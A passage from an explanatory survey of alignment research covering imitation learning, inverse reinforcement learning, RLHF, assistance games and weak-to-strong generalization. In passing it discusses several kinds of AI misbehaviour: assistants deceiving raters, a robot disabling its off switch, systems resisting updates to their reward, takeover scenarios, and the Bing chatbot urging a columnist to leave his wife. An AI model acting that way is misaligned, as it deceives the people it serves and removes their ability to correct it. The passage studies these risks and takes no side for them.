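Yudkowsky argued on Twitter in 2023 that a system able to simulate a human reasoning from ends to means must contain a rational subroutine that can reason that way itself. Cohen and Hutter agree, but point out that a system can work out a plan without carrying it out. To predict a swindler's next sentence, for example, an email assistant might work out how the swindler would empty an account, but it would not send that plan to the bank.

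The character destiny argument comes from a 2022 short story by Gwern Branwen, in which a system comes to act as if it were the superintelligent AI in a tale of conquest. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that the system would be imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to conquer the world, so their stories contain no plan that works. This reply holds for fiction but is less convincing for text presented as fact. A perfect continuation of a technical report on a break-in at a power company would contain steps that work, which is the same difficulty that the list of primes raises.

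Christiano's argument, which Cohen and Hutter name after Descartes' deceiving demon, concerns a predictor that considers every possible program as an explanation of its data. Some of those programs simulate whole universes, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that many of these would contain agents with preferences. Such agents might broadcast accurate predictions for a while so that the predictor relies on them, then give a false one at a crucial moment. Cohen and Hutter object that the agents would have to pick out our world, and the right spot in it, among many others. A program that specified our world and that spot directly would be simpler, so the predictor should give it more weight. Christiano has argued that agents could easily identify predictors worth manipulating, and thinks it only possible that the argument applies to the AI that people will build.

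### How good the imitation has to be

Even if no part of an imitator is scheming, it can fail by copying its teacher imperfectly, and rare disasters barely raise the log loss. If it matches its teacher except for one disastrous decision in a million, its average loss is only −ln(1 − 0.000001), or about one millionth, higher per decision than a perfect copy's.

Taking over the world requires a long series of competent actions, which random errors are unlikely to produce. So this weakness matters less for extinction than for disasters that a single action can cause. Cohen and Hutter observe that a takeover would be easy to distinguish from human behaviour, but this is little reassurance if nobody can distinguish it until it starts.

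*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) gives a stronger guarantee for an imitator that can ask for help. The imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to hand the decision to the demonstrator. These requests for help soon become rare. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, there is an upper limit on how likely it can be with the imitator acting. The guarantee does not require the task to restart after each attempt, so it covers cases where one mistake changes everything that follows. But it does require a demonstrator who stays available and who would herself have avoided disaster.

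A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that humans, and therefore imitations of them, may be unsafe in extreme or unusual circumstances. If an assistant that learned from a person's old emails gained control of a national power grid, those emails would contain no examples of what to do. The assistant might wrongly predict what the person would do, or it might correctly predict that they would panic and then act the same way.

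The safety of an imitator also depends on which humans it imitates. Cohen and Hutter rely only on the claim that very few people would accept extinction, which is reassuring if the system imitates a typical person or someone its developers chose with care. But a base model has learned from millions of people, including murderers, and a user can ask it to continue a murderer's diary. The typical person's preferences then offer little protection, and the harm the model could do is limited mainly by the murderer's ability, plus whatever extra ability the predictor reveals.

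Copying and speed weaken the historical premise further. A million copies of one person, each working a hundred times faster than she does, would do the work of about 100 million people with the same aims. Each copy could pass a test of resemblance to her while the copies together did something no human has ever done. The commenter who replied to Matthew expected large numbers to help, because many imitators would keep any one of them from taking control. That is more plausible if they imitate different people, since copies of one person would share her blind spots and might all fail at once.

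### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, is a rare public example of misbehaviour that may have come from imitation alone. In February 2023 it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers it badly misaligned, but in a very human way. By contrast, he expects reinforcement learning to produce AIs that pursue their goals ruthlessly.

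Byrnes believes that Microsoft trained its chatbot Sydney without reinforcement learning, first on general text and then on sample dialogues. Outsiders inferred this from Microsoft's fullest description of the training, which mentions no reinforcement learning, and from an employee's later remarks about new versions. If they are right, Sydney's behaviour fits Cohen and Hutter's argument, since people also make unwanted declarations of love. The behaviour is weak evidence about extinction, because a chatbot with so little power could not have caused extinction however it was trained.

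## Inferring what the teacher wants

In preference inference, the learner tries to get past the limits of imitation by working out what the teacher is trying to achieve and then pursuing it more competently than she can. This is difficult because her behaviour alone does not show which parts of it were mistakes.

### From behaviour to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the inverse problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward to optimise. They argued that a reward often describes behaviour much more compactly than a policy does. "Get there quickly without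 hitting anyone" applies even to roads that no recorded driver has used, unlike a list of what one driver did at each junction.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Record what the person does in each situation.
2. Assume a behavioural model, which gives the behaviour that any particular reward would lead her to.
3. Find the reward, or the range of rewards, that best explains the record.
4. Train a policy to score well on that reward.

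The simplest behavioural model is that she always takes the best action, but then a single slip is enough to rule out her true reward. Most researchers therefore assume noisy choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a|s) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s,b)).

Q(s,a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The sum runs over every action b available to her, so the probability of action a is proportional to exp(β Q(s,a)). The number β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random. If she has two actions to choose from and one is worth 1 more than the other, she picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5.

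A learner can use this formula to compute a probability distribution over candidate rewards. It gives each candidate a starting probability, multiplies that by the probability of the recorded actions under that candidate, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Computing Q is slow because the learner has to solve the entire task again for every candidate, and solving a video game once can take hours or days.

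### Comparisons and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Inverse reinforcement learning also needs a person who can do the task. In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, Carroll (2018) points out that nobody can demonstrate how to control a robot with ten arms or run an economy, but people may still be able to say which of two attempts they prefer.

The Bradley–Terry model applies noisy choice to such comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two replies, the probability that a rater prefers A is

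P(A over B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). There is no β because the scale of r does its job. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a rater who perceives each reply's reward plus a random error and picks whichever total is larger. If the errors are independent and follow a particular lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly this formula.

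Comparisons also save computation. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), a learner inferred rewards from rankings of whole demonstrations. To test a candidate reward, the learner only had to add up the reward in each demonstration and check the totals against the ranking. It could draw 100,000 candidate rewards in five minutes on a laptop.

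Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn a base language model into an assistant:

1. Clone sample replies written by people. The result is a reference policy, π_ref.
2. Show raters pairs of replies to the same prompt, and fit a reward model r by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the policy π that maximises the average reward minus λ·D(π‖π_ref).

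D is the KL divergence with the learner's policy as its first argument, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The best policy gives reply y to prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/λ).

Suppose the cloned email assistant attaches the file 10% of the time, and the reward model scores a reply with the file 2 points above the same reply without it. The reward model can learn this preference even from a rater who often forgets attachments, because that rater can still notice when one is missing. The best policy then attaches the file 45% of the time at λ = 1 and 86% of the time at λ = 0.5.

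This is how RLHF can improve a system beyond the demonstrations it started from. Zeng and colleagues report that models trained only on demonstrations generally do worse than models that also go through steps 2 and 3, partly because the reward guides the search towards replies better than any in the demonstrations. Comparisons are also usually cheaper to collect than demonstrations. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the reward difference between two replies depends only on π and π_ref. Developers can then train the policy on the raters' choices without a separate reward model.

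Adding the same constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt changes nothing, because only differences enter the formula. But systematic errors by the raters do matter. If raters prefer confident replies to correct ones, the reward model will score confidence highly, and step 3 will produce more of it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, warn that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful replies, which gives the assistant an incentive to deceive them.

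### When the error is in the choice itself

Rohin Shah described the underlying dilemma in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). If the learner assumes that people act optimally, it will infer a reward that their actual behaviour maximises, so optimising that reward will reproduce human performance. Shah gives the example of a graduate student who procrastinates, works frantically and misses a paper deadline. A learner that assumes the student acted optimally would infer that the student likes missing deadlines.

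A noisy-choice model relaxes the assumption, but only for random mistakes. Suppose someone picks cake over salad at 88% of her lunches. With β = 1, the formula gives a total pull towards cake of 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. That pull could be the sum of v, how much better cake is for her than salad by her own considered standards, and b, a bias that might come from the cake's place at the front of the counter. We can infer only the sum from her choices. She might have v = 2 and no bias, or v = −1 and a bias of 3.

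Counting salad as 0, three policies for choosing her lunch would score as follows:

| Policy | Preference +2, no bias | Preference −1, bias 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy her (cake 88% of the time) | 1.76 | −0.88 |
| Always cake | 2 | −1 |
| Always salad | 0 | 0 |

A learner that assumes no bias infers a preference of +2 and always serves cake. If it is right, it does better than she does. If her preference is really −1, it does worse than a plain copy, because it treats the 12% of lunches at which she resisted the cake as noise and serves cake at those too. Watching more lunches doesn't help, since both explanations predict that she takes the cake 88% of the time.

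In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair" because it determines what the AI should do differently from the person. Machine learning's usual standard, accuracy, doesn't help here, because a perfectly accurate model of what a person eats for lunch would only reproduce her choices, mistakes included.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

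When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this does not separate a person's values from her errors. It describes a person as a reward and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases.

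They assume that the learner already knows what she would do in every situation. Even then, every possible reward fits, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into her behaviour. To compare the candidates, they measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits also generates her behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three absurd pairs come close to that limit, because a few extra lines of code are enough to build each of them from her behaviour:

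- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

If the email teacher wants to do exactly what she does, forgetting attachments is one of her goals.

Any sensible explanation of the teacher's behaviour has an opposite that is about as simple. If we start with the correct reward and planner, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it plans, the behaviour stays the same. The assistant therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether its teacher wants her clients to be pleased or annoyed.

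The results assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that an explanation people would accept is considerably longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, though judgments about this differ between cultures and sometimes change in one person from one occasion to the next. Even if the acceptable explanation were not longer, the reversed explanation would still be a problem.

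People nevertheless infer each other's wishes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which people cannot have learned from observation alone. Shah suggested that people use their own minds as a stand-in for the other person's planner. Someone who has never cared for hip-hop can watch a person dance to it and conclude that the dancer enjoys it, because he too does things he enjoys. Shah added that this works less well across cultures.

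So the theorem shows that the inferred preferences depend on an assumption that we cannot check, however much behaviour we observe. It does not show that inference is impossible. Engineers make such an assumption whenever they use the noisy-choice formula, which rules out a person who always picks the worst option.

Christiano makes a similar point using an idealised case. In his "easy" problem, the learner has unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He regarded the problem as wide open. Progress in AI mostly improves prediction, which the table already makes perfect. He thought cognitive scientists were more likely to say the question was badly defined than to answer it. He also thought the most likely principled answer to what the brain optimises was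 something like reproductive success, which is not what the learner is meant to find.

### What a correct model still leaves open

Even a learner that knows exactly how the person chooses can't always recover her reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the remaining ambiguity for the three standard behavioural models: optimal choice, noisy choice, and a variant of noisy choice in which the person also values varied behaviour. In all three, the ambiguity is harmless if the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was learned. It may not be harmless if actions have different consequences in a new environment, or if the learner weighs the future differently.

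Suppose, for example, that a person doesn't care whether she is in the kitchen, and her discount factor is 0.9, meaning that a reward one step later counts for 0.9 times as much. Now suppose she also receives three extra rewards: +90 for entering the kitchen, −10 for each further step she stays there, and −100 for leaving. If she enters and leaves at the next step, she gets 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. If she stays for ever, the discounted penalties add up to −90, so the total is again 0. The extra rewards never affect her behaviour, so no record of her behaviour can rule them out.

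They cancel only at a discount factor of exactly 0.9. A learner that optimised them with a factor of 0.89 would value moving into the kitchen permanently at about +9, and one that used 0.91 would value it at about −11. Multiplying all three rewards by a thousand would also multiply those errors by a thousand, without changing what she does.

The same kind of cancellation can cause large errors when the behavioural model is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if the learner assumes a wrong discount factor, however small the mistake, the reward it infers can be about 0.5 or more from the true one. At that distance, the two rewards are almost unrelated. The same is true of a small mistake about the consequences of the teacher's actions. Optimal choice is the most fragile of the three models because it tolerates no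 misspecification, while the other two tolerate several other kinds.

These are worst cases, and they don't show how often a learner would make such large errors with an ordinary person's reward. Experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, which Skalse and Abate summarise, are more encouraging. They confirmed that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

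### Three ways to misread a person

Steinhardt and Evans give examples of the practical effects of a wrong model. They worry that a learner can predict a person's actions well while misunderstanding what she can do, what she knows, or what she is planning.

If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will wrongly conclude that she wanted a walk rather than a drink. Similarly, if someone keeps forgetting and resetting a password, a learner that does not model forgetting may wrongly conclude that she likes resetting passwords.

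In the procrastination example, a small simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A learner that assumes her choices are optimal apart from random noise expects her to do the task on the first day if it is worthwhile to her. After she has waited six days, the learner is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally finishes, it attributes her whole sequence of choices to noise and returns to roughly its original guess. A second learner allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the immediate future, and it never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

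Long plans are especially easy to misread. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that believes she enjoys boring work predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A learner that understands her goal but gets a few details of the plan wrong may do worse, so selecting for predictive accuracy can favour the wrong account of what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that a real person's work would contain many small signs of its purpose, which would help the better account make more accurate predictions. They think this is reasonable, but note that researchers in language modelling once wrongly expected grammar-based models to predict text better than simple word statistics.

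### Keeping the learner uncertain

One response is to keep the learner uncertain about the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed this in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which most researchers now call an assistance game. A human and an assistant act in the same environment and share the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The assistant's reward depends on θ and not on the human's approval, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling her and has a reason to learn more about what she wants.

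In the cake example, suppose the assistant considers the two explanations equally likely. Always serving cake has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Finding out which explanation is correct first raises this to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, because the assistant would switch to salad if she preferred it. It should therefore ask whenever asking reduces the value by less than 0.5.

A similar calculation gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth +2 or −1. Letting a well-informed person veto it is worth 1, and going ahead without her is worth 0.5. But if she makes the right decision only with probability q, letting her decide is worth 1.5q − 0.5, so the robot does better without her whenever q is below two thirds. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot never disables the switch if the human is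 fully rational. If she is not, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. An unreliable veto can only do harm if the robot is certain its plan is good.

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the blueprint, which could be any of more than 10^400. The assistant gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each wrong one. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, instead learns to predict the blueprint and the player's next action, and uses both predictions to plan.

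With a simulated player, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the player's own actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF, which they found hard to apply to the game.

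*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the theory to a human and an assistant who start without a common language and have to learn to communicate by watching each other. It gives efficient algorithms whose total reward approaches a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies in hindsight would have earned. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the assistance game to language-model agents that have to decide when a question is worth the user's time. To make the tests more realistic, the simulated user differs from the assistant's model of the user.

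A learner that is uncertain about the reward still needs a model of how the human behaves. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit that what the assistant should conclude from an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. Her silence about the cake is informative only if she would have objected to a lunch she disliked. After a thousand lunches, a learner whose model does not allow for bias will be practically certain that she prefers cake, and will have no reason to ask. A learner that allows for bias stays uncertain and keeps asking, but someone has to build that possibility into its model.

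*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. A utility function ranks all outcomes for a person on a single scale, and being unsure which one she has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If some of her values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued values can be, she has no such function for the assistant to estimate. The objection has no force in Minecraft, where the experimenters choose the blueprint, but it is much stronger for a person torn between a career and a family.

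### Asking for more than behaviour

In the cake example, the learner could get more evidence by asking the teacher to choose the night before. If she consistently orders salad then, that suggests the cake's position influences her at the counter. But treating the evening choice as her real preference is another normative assumption, since she might be trying to impress a colleague when she makes it.

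The assumption may still be a good one, and recent work tries to learn more from each question. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks for explanations about the parts of its inferred reward that may be wrong. It compares how much each feature of a task varies across demonstrations with the variation expected from people who do or do not care about that feature. For example, a person who cares how close the robot's arm comes to a laptop should keep that distance fairly constant. The expected variation comes from simulated people who follow the noisy-choice formula, so a systematic error in real people could still mislead the robot about what to ask.

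*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning the reward separately from any policy, so that experts can inspect and edit it. Their feedback could range from marking a flaw to rewriting part of the reward. Someone who noticed that a reward favoured missed deadlines could then correct it before any system optimised it. The proposal has not been fully tested, and it relies on people recognising the flaws. Missed flaws could matter even if they are small because, as Carroll notes, optimisation can amplify small mistakes in a learned reward.

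### Estimating the errors

Designers could also have the learner estimate a person's biases along with her preferences. Shah tried this with deep learning, adding the assumptions that people are often close to rational and that they plan in similar ways on similar tasks. In simplified settings where people were systematically biased, the method could do somewhat better than assuming they acted optimally. Shah told the Future of Life Institute that the results were not great and that his overall view was "maybe more on the negative side".

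Later work mostly models particular human limitations. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) accounts for what people pay attention to when they plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) allows a person to look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not require the demonstrator to be optimal and works with a set of feasible rewards rather than a single one. Each method allows for a plausible kind of human error but can mislead the learner if people err in some other way.

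Laidlaw and colleagues showed how much the choice of model matters in Minecraft. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models of the players. A model trained to approximate noisy choice had an average log loss of about 12 per action, while the best clone of the players had about 1.9. But the clone's small errors compounded, and after ten minutes it had built only 41% of a house, while people had built 80%. A model that combined the clone with a planner had a log loss of about 2 and built 75% of a house, and models of this kind produced the best assistants.

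The experimenters could separate the players' goals from their errors because they had shown each player the blueprint. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming that people given a blueprint want to build what it shows. The assumption is sensible, and developers could make similar ones about many assigned tasks. It is much less clear whether people make the same mistakes with their own savings or children as they do with an assigned Minecraft house.

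### Inferring less

For many purposes, a learner may need to infer only a person's narrow, instrumental preferences, such as wanting a file attached to an email, and not everything the person values or ultimately wants from life. Christiano accepts that inference works in sufficiently narrow domains, where people behave approximately rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He thought it could work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

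Shah prefers narrow inference partly because people's present values do not extend reliably to situations they have never considered. For example, if people existed as software and could copy themselves, a system that had inferred a commitment to one vote per person might let somebody win every election by making millions of copies. Updating the inferred reward as people change their minds does not fully solve this, because a system optimising today's reward has an incentive to prevent the update, or may start long-term projects that are hard to stop later. He would rather build AI that does what people currently want and evolves with them.

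The recent successes with assistance games are narrow, since the assistant infers one blueprint or one request at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the approach to language models by giving a simulated user a hidden task and having another model judge whether the assistant completed it. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the user never sees, giving the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user missed. Someone still has to write the tests or recognise a completed task. A programmer can often do that for software, but a legislator choosing between two infrastructure bills may have no comparable test.

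## Surpassing the teacher with only the teacher's data

A learner can sometimes outperform its teacher if something in the teacher's data already separates good behaviour from bad, even when nobody has written a test for the task or identified the teacher's mistakes. The simplest case is a group of teachers who make different mistakes but tend to agree when they are right.

### Averaging out mistakes

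Suppose three teachers answer the same yes-or-no questions. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of the questions and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. With eleven such teachers, the majority is right on about 92%. But if all eleven learned from the same faulty textbook and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent but each teacher is right on only 40% of the questions, the majority of eleven is right on about 25%.

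A learner trained by behavioural cloning gives each answer as often as the three teachers do, rather than always giving the majority answer, so it is right 70% of the time. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved in *Transcendence* (2024) that an exact copy of several teachers who all answer the same questions can never beat the best of them, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

The vote comes from how developers sample answers from the trained policy. They usually set a temperature τ, which raises each answer's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two of the three teachers say yes, the learner says yes 67% of the time at τ = 1, 80% at τ = 0.5 and 99.9% at τ = 0.1. As τ approaches zero, the learner almost always gives the majority's answer.

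Data from one teacher is enough for an assistant to surpass her if her mistakes are random and she is right more often than not. Sampling at a low temperature favors her most common action. If the email teacher forgets one attachment in five, the assistant will always attach the file, but if she forgets three in five, it will never attach it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess by training small language models on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. The training data didn't include the board, the rules or anyone's rating. Zhang and colleagues then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different levels.

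The models surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures. At τ = 0.001, the first two models both reached a rating of about 1500, which for one of them was about 500 points above the best player it had learned from. The third model, which had learned from players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 percentage points. This is expected if weak players mostly play sensible moves and occasionally blunder, with different players making different blunders.

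Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its teachers were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes them. They found that players' moves in common positions became less varied as the rating limit rose, but this measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The third model may instead have failed because a model of this size can't play much better than 1500 without a board, since both successful models stopped near that rating. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

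Later work shows that the teachers need not be right most of the time. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts and gave each simulated expert correct beliefs about some of them and random false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. On a typical question, about 20 experts agree on the right answer, while the other 80 give many different wrong ones.

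A vote fails when people share misconceptions about a subject they don't know, as they often do. Abreu and colleagues point out that a learner can still gain if people write mostly about what they do know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right on 90% of questions in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test that covers both fields equally, each scores 60%. If they write equally often about everything, a learner that imitates both also scores 60%. If the specialist writes four fifths of the text in each field, the learner scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, even at a temperature of 1. With two teachers, the learner gains only if the one who writes more about a question tends to answer it better, which isn't the case in subjects that mainly attract uninformed writers.

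A learner might also combine facts known to different teachers. If one teacher knows which town a woman lives in and another knows who the town's mayor is, the learner could name the woman's mayor even though neither teacher can. This can work if training favours storing the two facts separately and combining them, rather than memorising the answer to every question.

### Extrapolating from worse behaviour to better

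If every driver in the data brakes too early, a policy that follows their majority vote will too. To do better, the learner needs some evidence of which changes are improvements, and ranked demonstrations can provide it. In T-REX, a method that Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, people rank whole demonstrations from worst to best. Developers fit a reward model to the ranking and train a policy on that reward. The ranking leaves open the possibility of behavior better than the best demonstration. If the reward model has captured what improves from one demonstration to the next, a policy that improves further in the same way will score higher than any of them.

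People may not be available to rank anything. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced D-REX, which produces the ranking by making a copy of the demonstrator worse:

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone many times with different amounts of random noise in its actions.
3. Assume that noisier runs are worse, and fit a reward model to the resulting ranking.
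4. Train a new policy on that reward with reinforcement learning.

D-REX did better than standard imitation learning on simulated robots and Atari games, and could significantly surpass the demonstrator. A ranking also rules out some of the rewards that demonstrations alone allow. For example, a reward that values everything equally is consistent with any demonstration, but not with a ranking that places one run above another.

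The paper also proves a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. A simplified version shows the idea. Write J for a policy's true expected reward and Ĵ for the reward it earns under the learned model, and suppose the two never differ by more than e for any policy. The learner maximises Ĵ, so its Ĵ is at least as high as that of the best possible policy. Allowing for an error of e on each side gives

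J(learner) ≥ J(best) − 2e.

The learner therefore beats any demonstrator who scores more than 2e below the best policy. If the best possible score is 100 and e is 15, the learner scores at least 70. That guarantees an improvement on a demonstrator who scores 60 but not on one who scores 80, so a poor teacher is easier to surpass.

The reward model is hard to get right because it has to be accurate for policies much better than any demonstration, and the data contain no such policies. Noise also worsens several aspects of behaviour at once. A clone that steers at random covers less distance and drives less smoothly, so a reward for distance and a reward for smoothness could both explain the ranking, but a car that maximises smoothness may never move.

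Sometimes a demonstrator performs badly only because of her equipment. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain et al., 2026) gives the example of an expert who controls a robot arm with a joystick that can move it only within a flat plane. A policy cloned from her demonstrations copies her roundabout route. Li and colleagues instead use the demonstrations to infer a reward for task progress, based on the state rather than her actions, and let the robot search for shorter routes. For states not in the demonstrations, the method estimates progress by interpolating over time. On a real robot arm, the learned policy finished the task in 11 seconds, ten times faster than the clone.

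But the expert may have taken some detours deliberately, for instance to keep the arm away from a laptop, and a robot rewarded only for progress has an incentive to cut those out too.

*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) presents a method for a learner that cannot perform any of the expert's actions, such as one that moves only diagonally while the expert moves along rows and columns. The method looks for states that both can reach and guides the learner through them. When the expert and learner had the same actions, the method earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But in both cases the learner also receives the task's reward, so its advantage over the expert doesn't come from the expert's data alone.

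Developers can also label each record with the author's skill or the result, train a predictor on the labelled data, and then have it generate output to match a better label. The email assistant could learn from old replies labelled with how long the recipient took to answer, then write replies to match the label "answered within an hour". Within the range of the data, this selects the teacher's better work, but also some replies that were just lucky, because certain recipients answer quickly whatever she writes. Beyond that range, the predictor has no examples to learn from. If a chess model has seen only games by players rated up to 1500, a request for a game between players rated 2500 might produce stronger chess, ordinary 1500 chess or nonsense, and the training loss would be the same in all three cases. The label may also not mean what the user hopes, since text presented as the work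 of the world's greatest doctor is more often advertising than medicine.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

A large language model may already know more about a task than its teacher does. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which task she means. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, with a small model in the role of a human who supervises a superhuman system. Their experiment has three steps:

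1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a large model on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(learner's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy from step 3. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the learner scores 75%, the learner has recovered half of the gap. A learner that does no better than its teacher has recovered none.

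Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on the weak labels | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest learners | An added confidence term raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest learner |
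| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; can exceed 40% when teacher and learner are close in size | Training through models of intermediate size helped, especially for large learners |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the learner to predict the text of the replies added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence term rewards the learner for being sure of its own answer, even when that answer differs from the label. It helps most when the learner is much stronger than the teacher and slightly lowers performance when the learner is small. In the chess remedy, the small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for a larger one still, and so on. None of the remedies worked on every task.

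The reward modelling result is the most worrying, because reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on reward models. Burns and colleagues conclude that the ordinary version of this method will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They raised the figure to between 30% and 40% by also stopping training when the learner's true accuracy peaked, but finding that point requires the correct answers. They left open why the results were so much worse for reward modelling than for the language benchmarks, and whether their reward models would stay accurate once a policy was trained to score well on them.

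### When disagreeing with the teacher is an improvement

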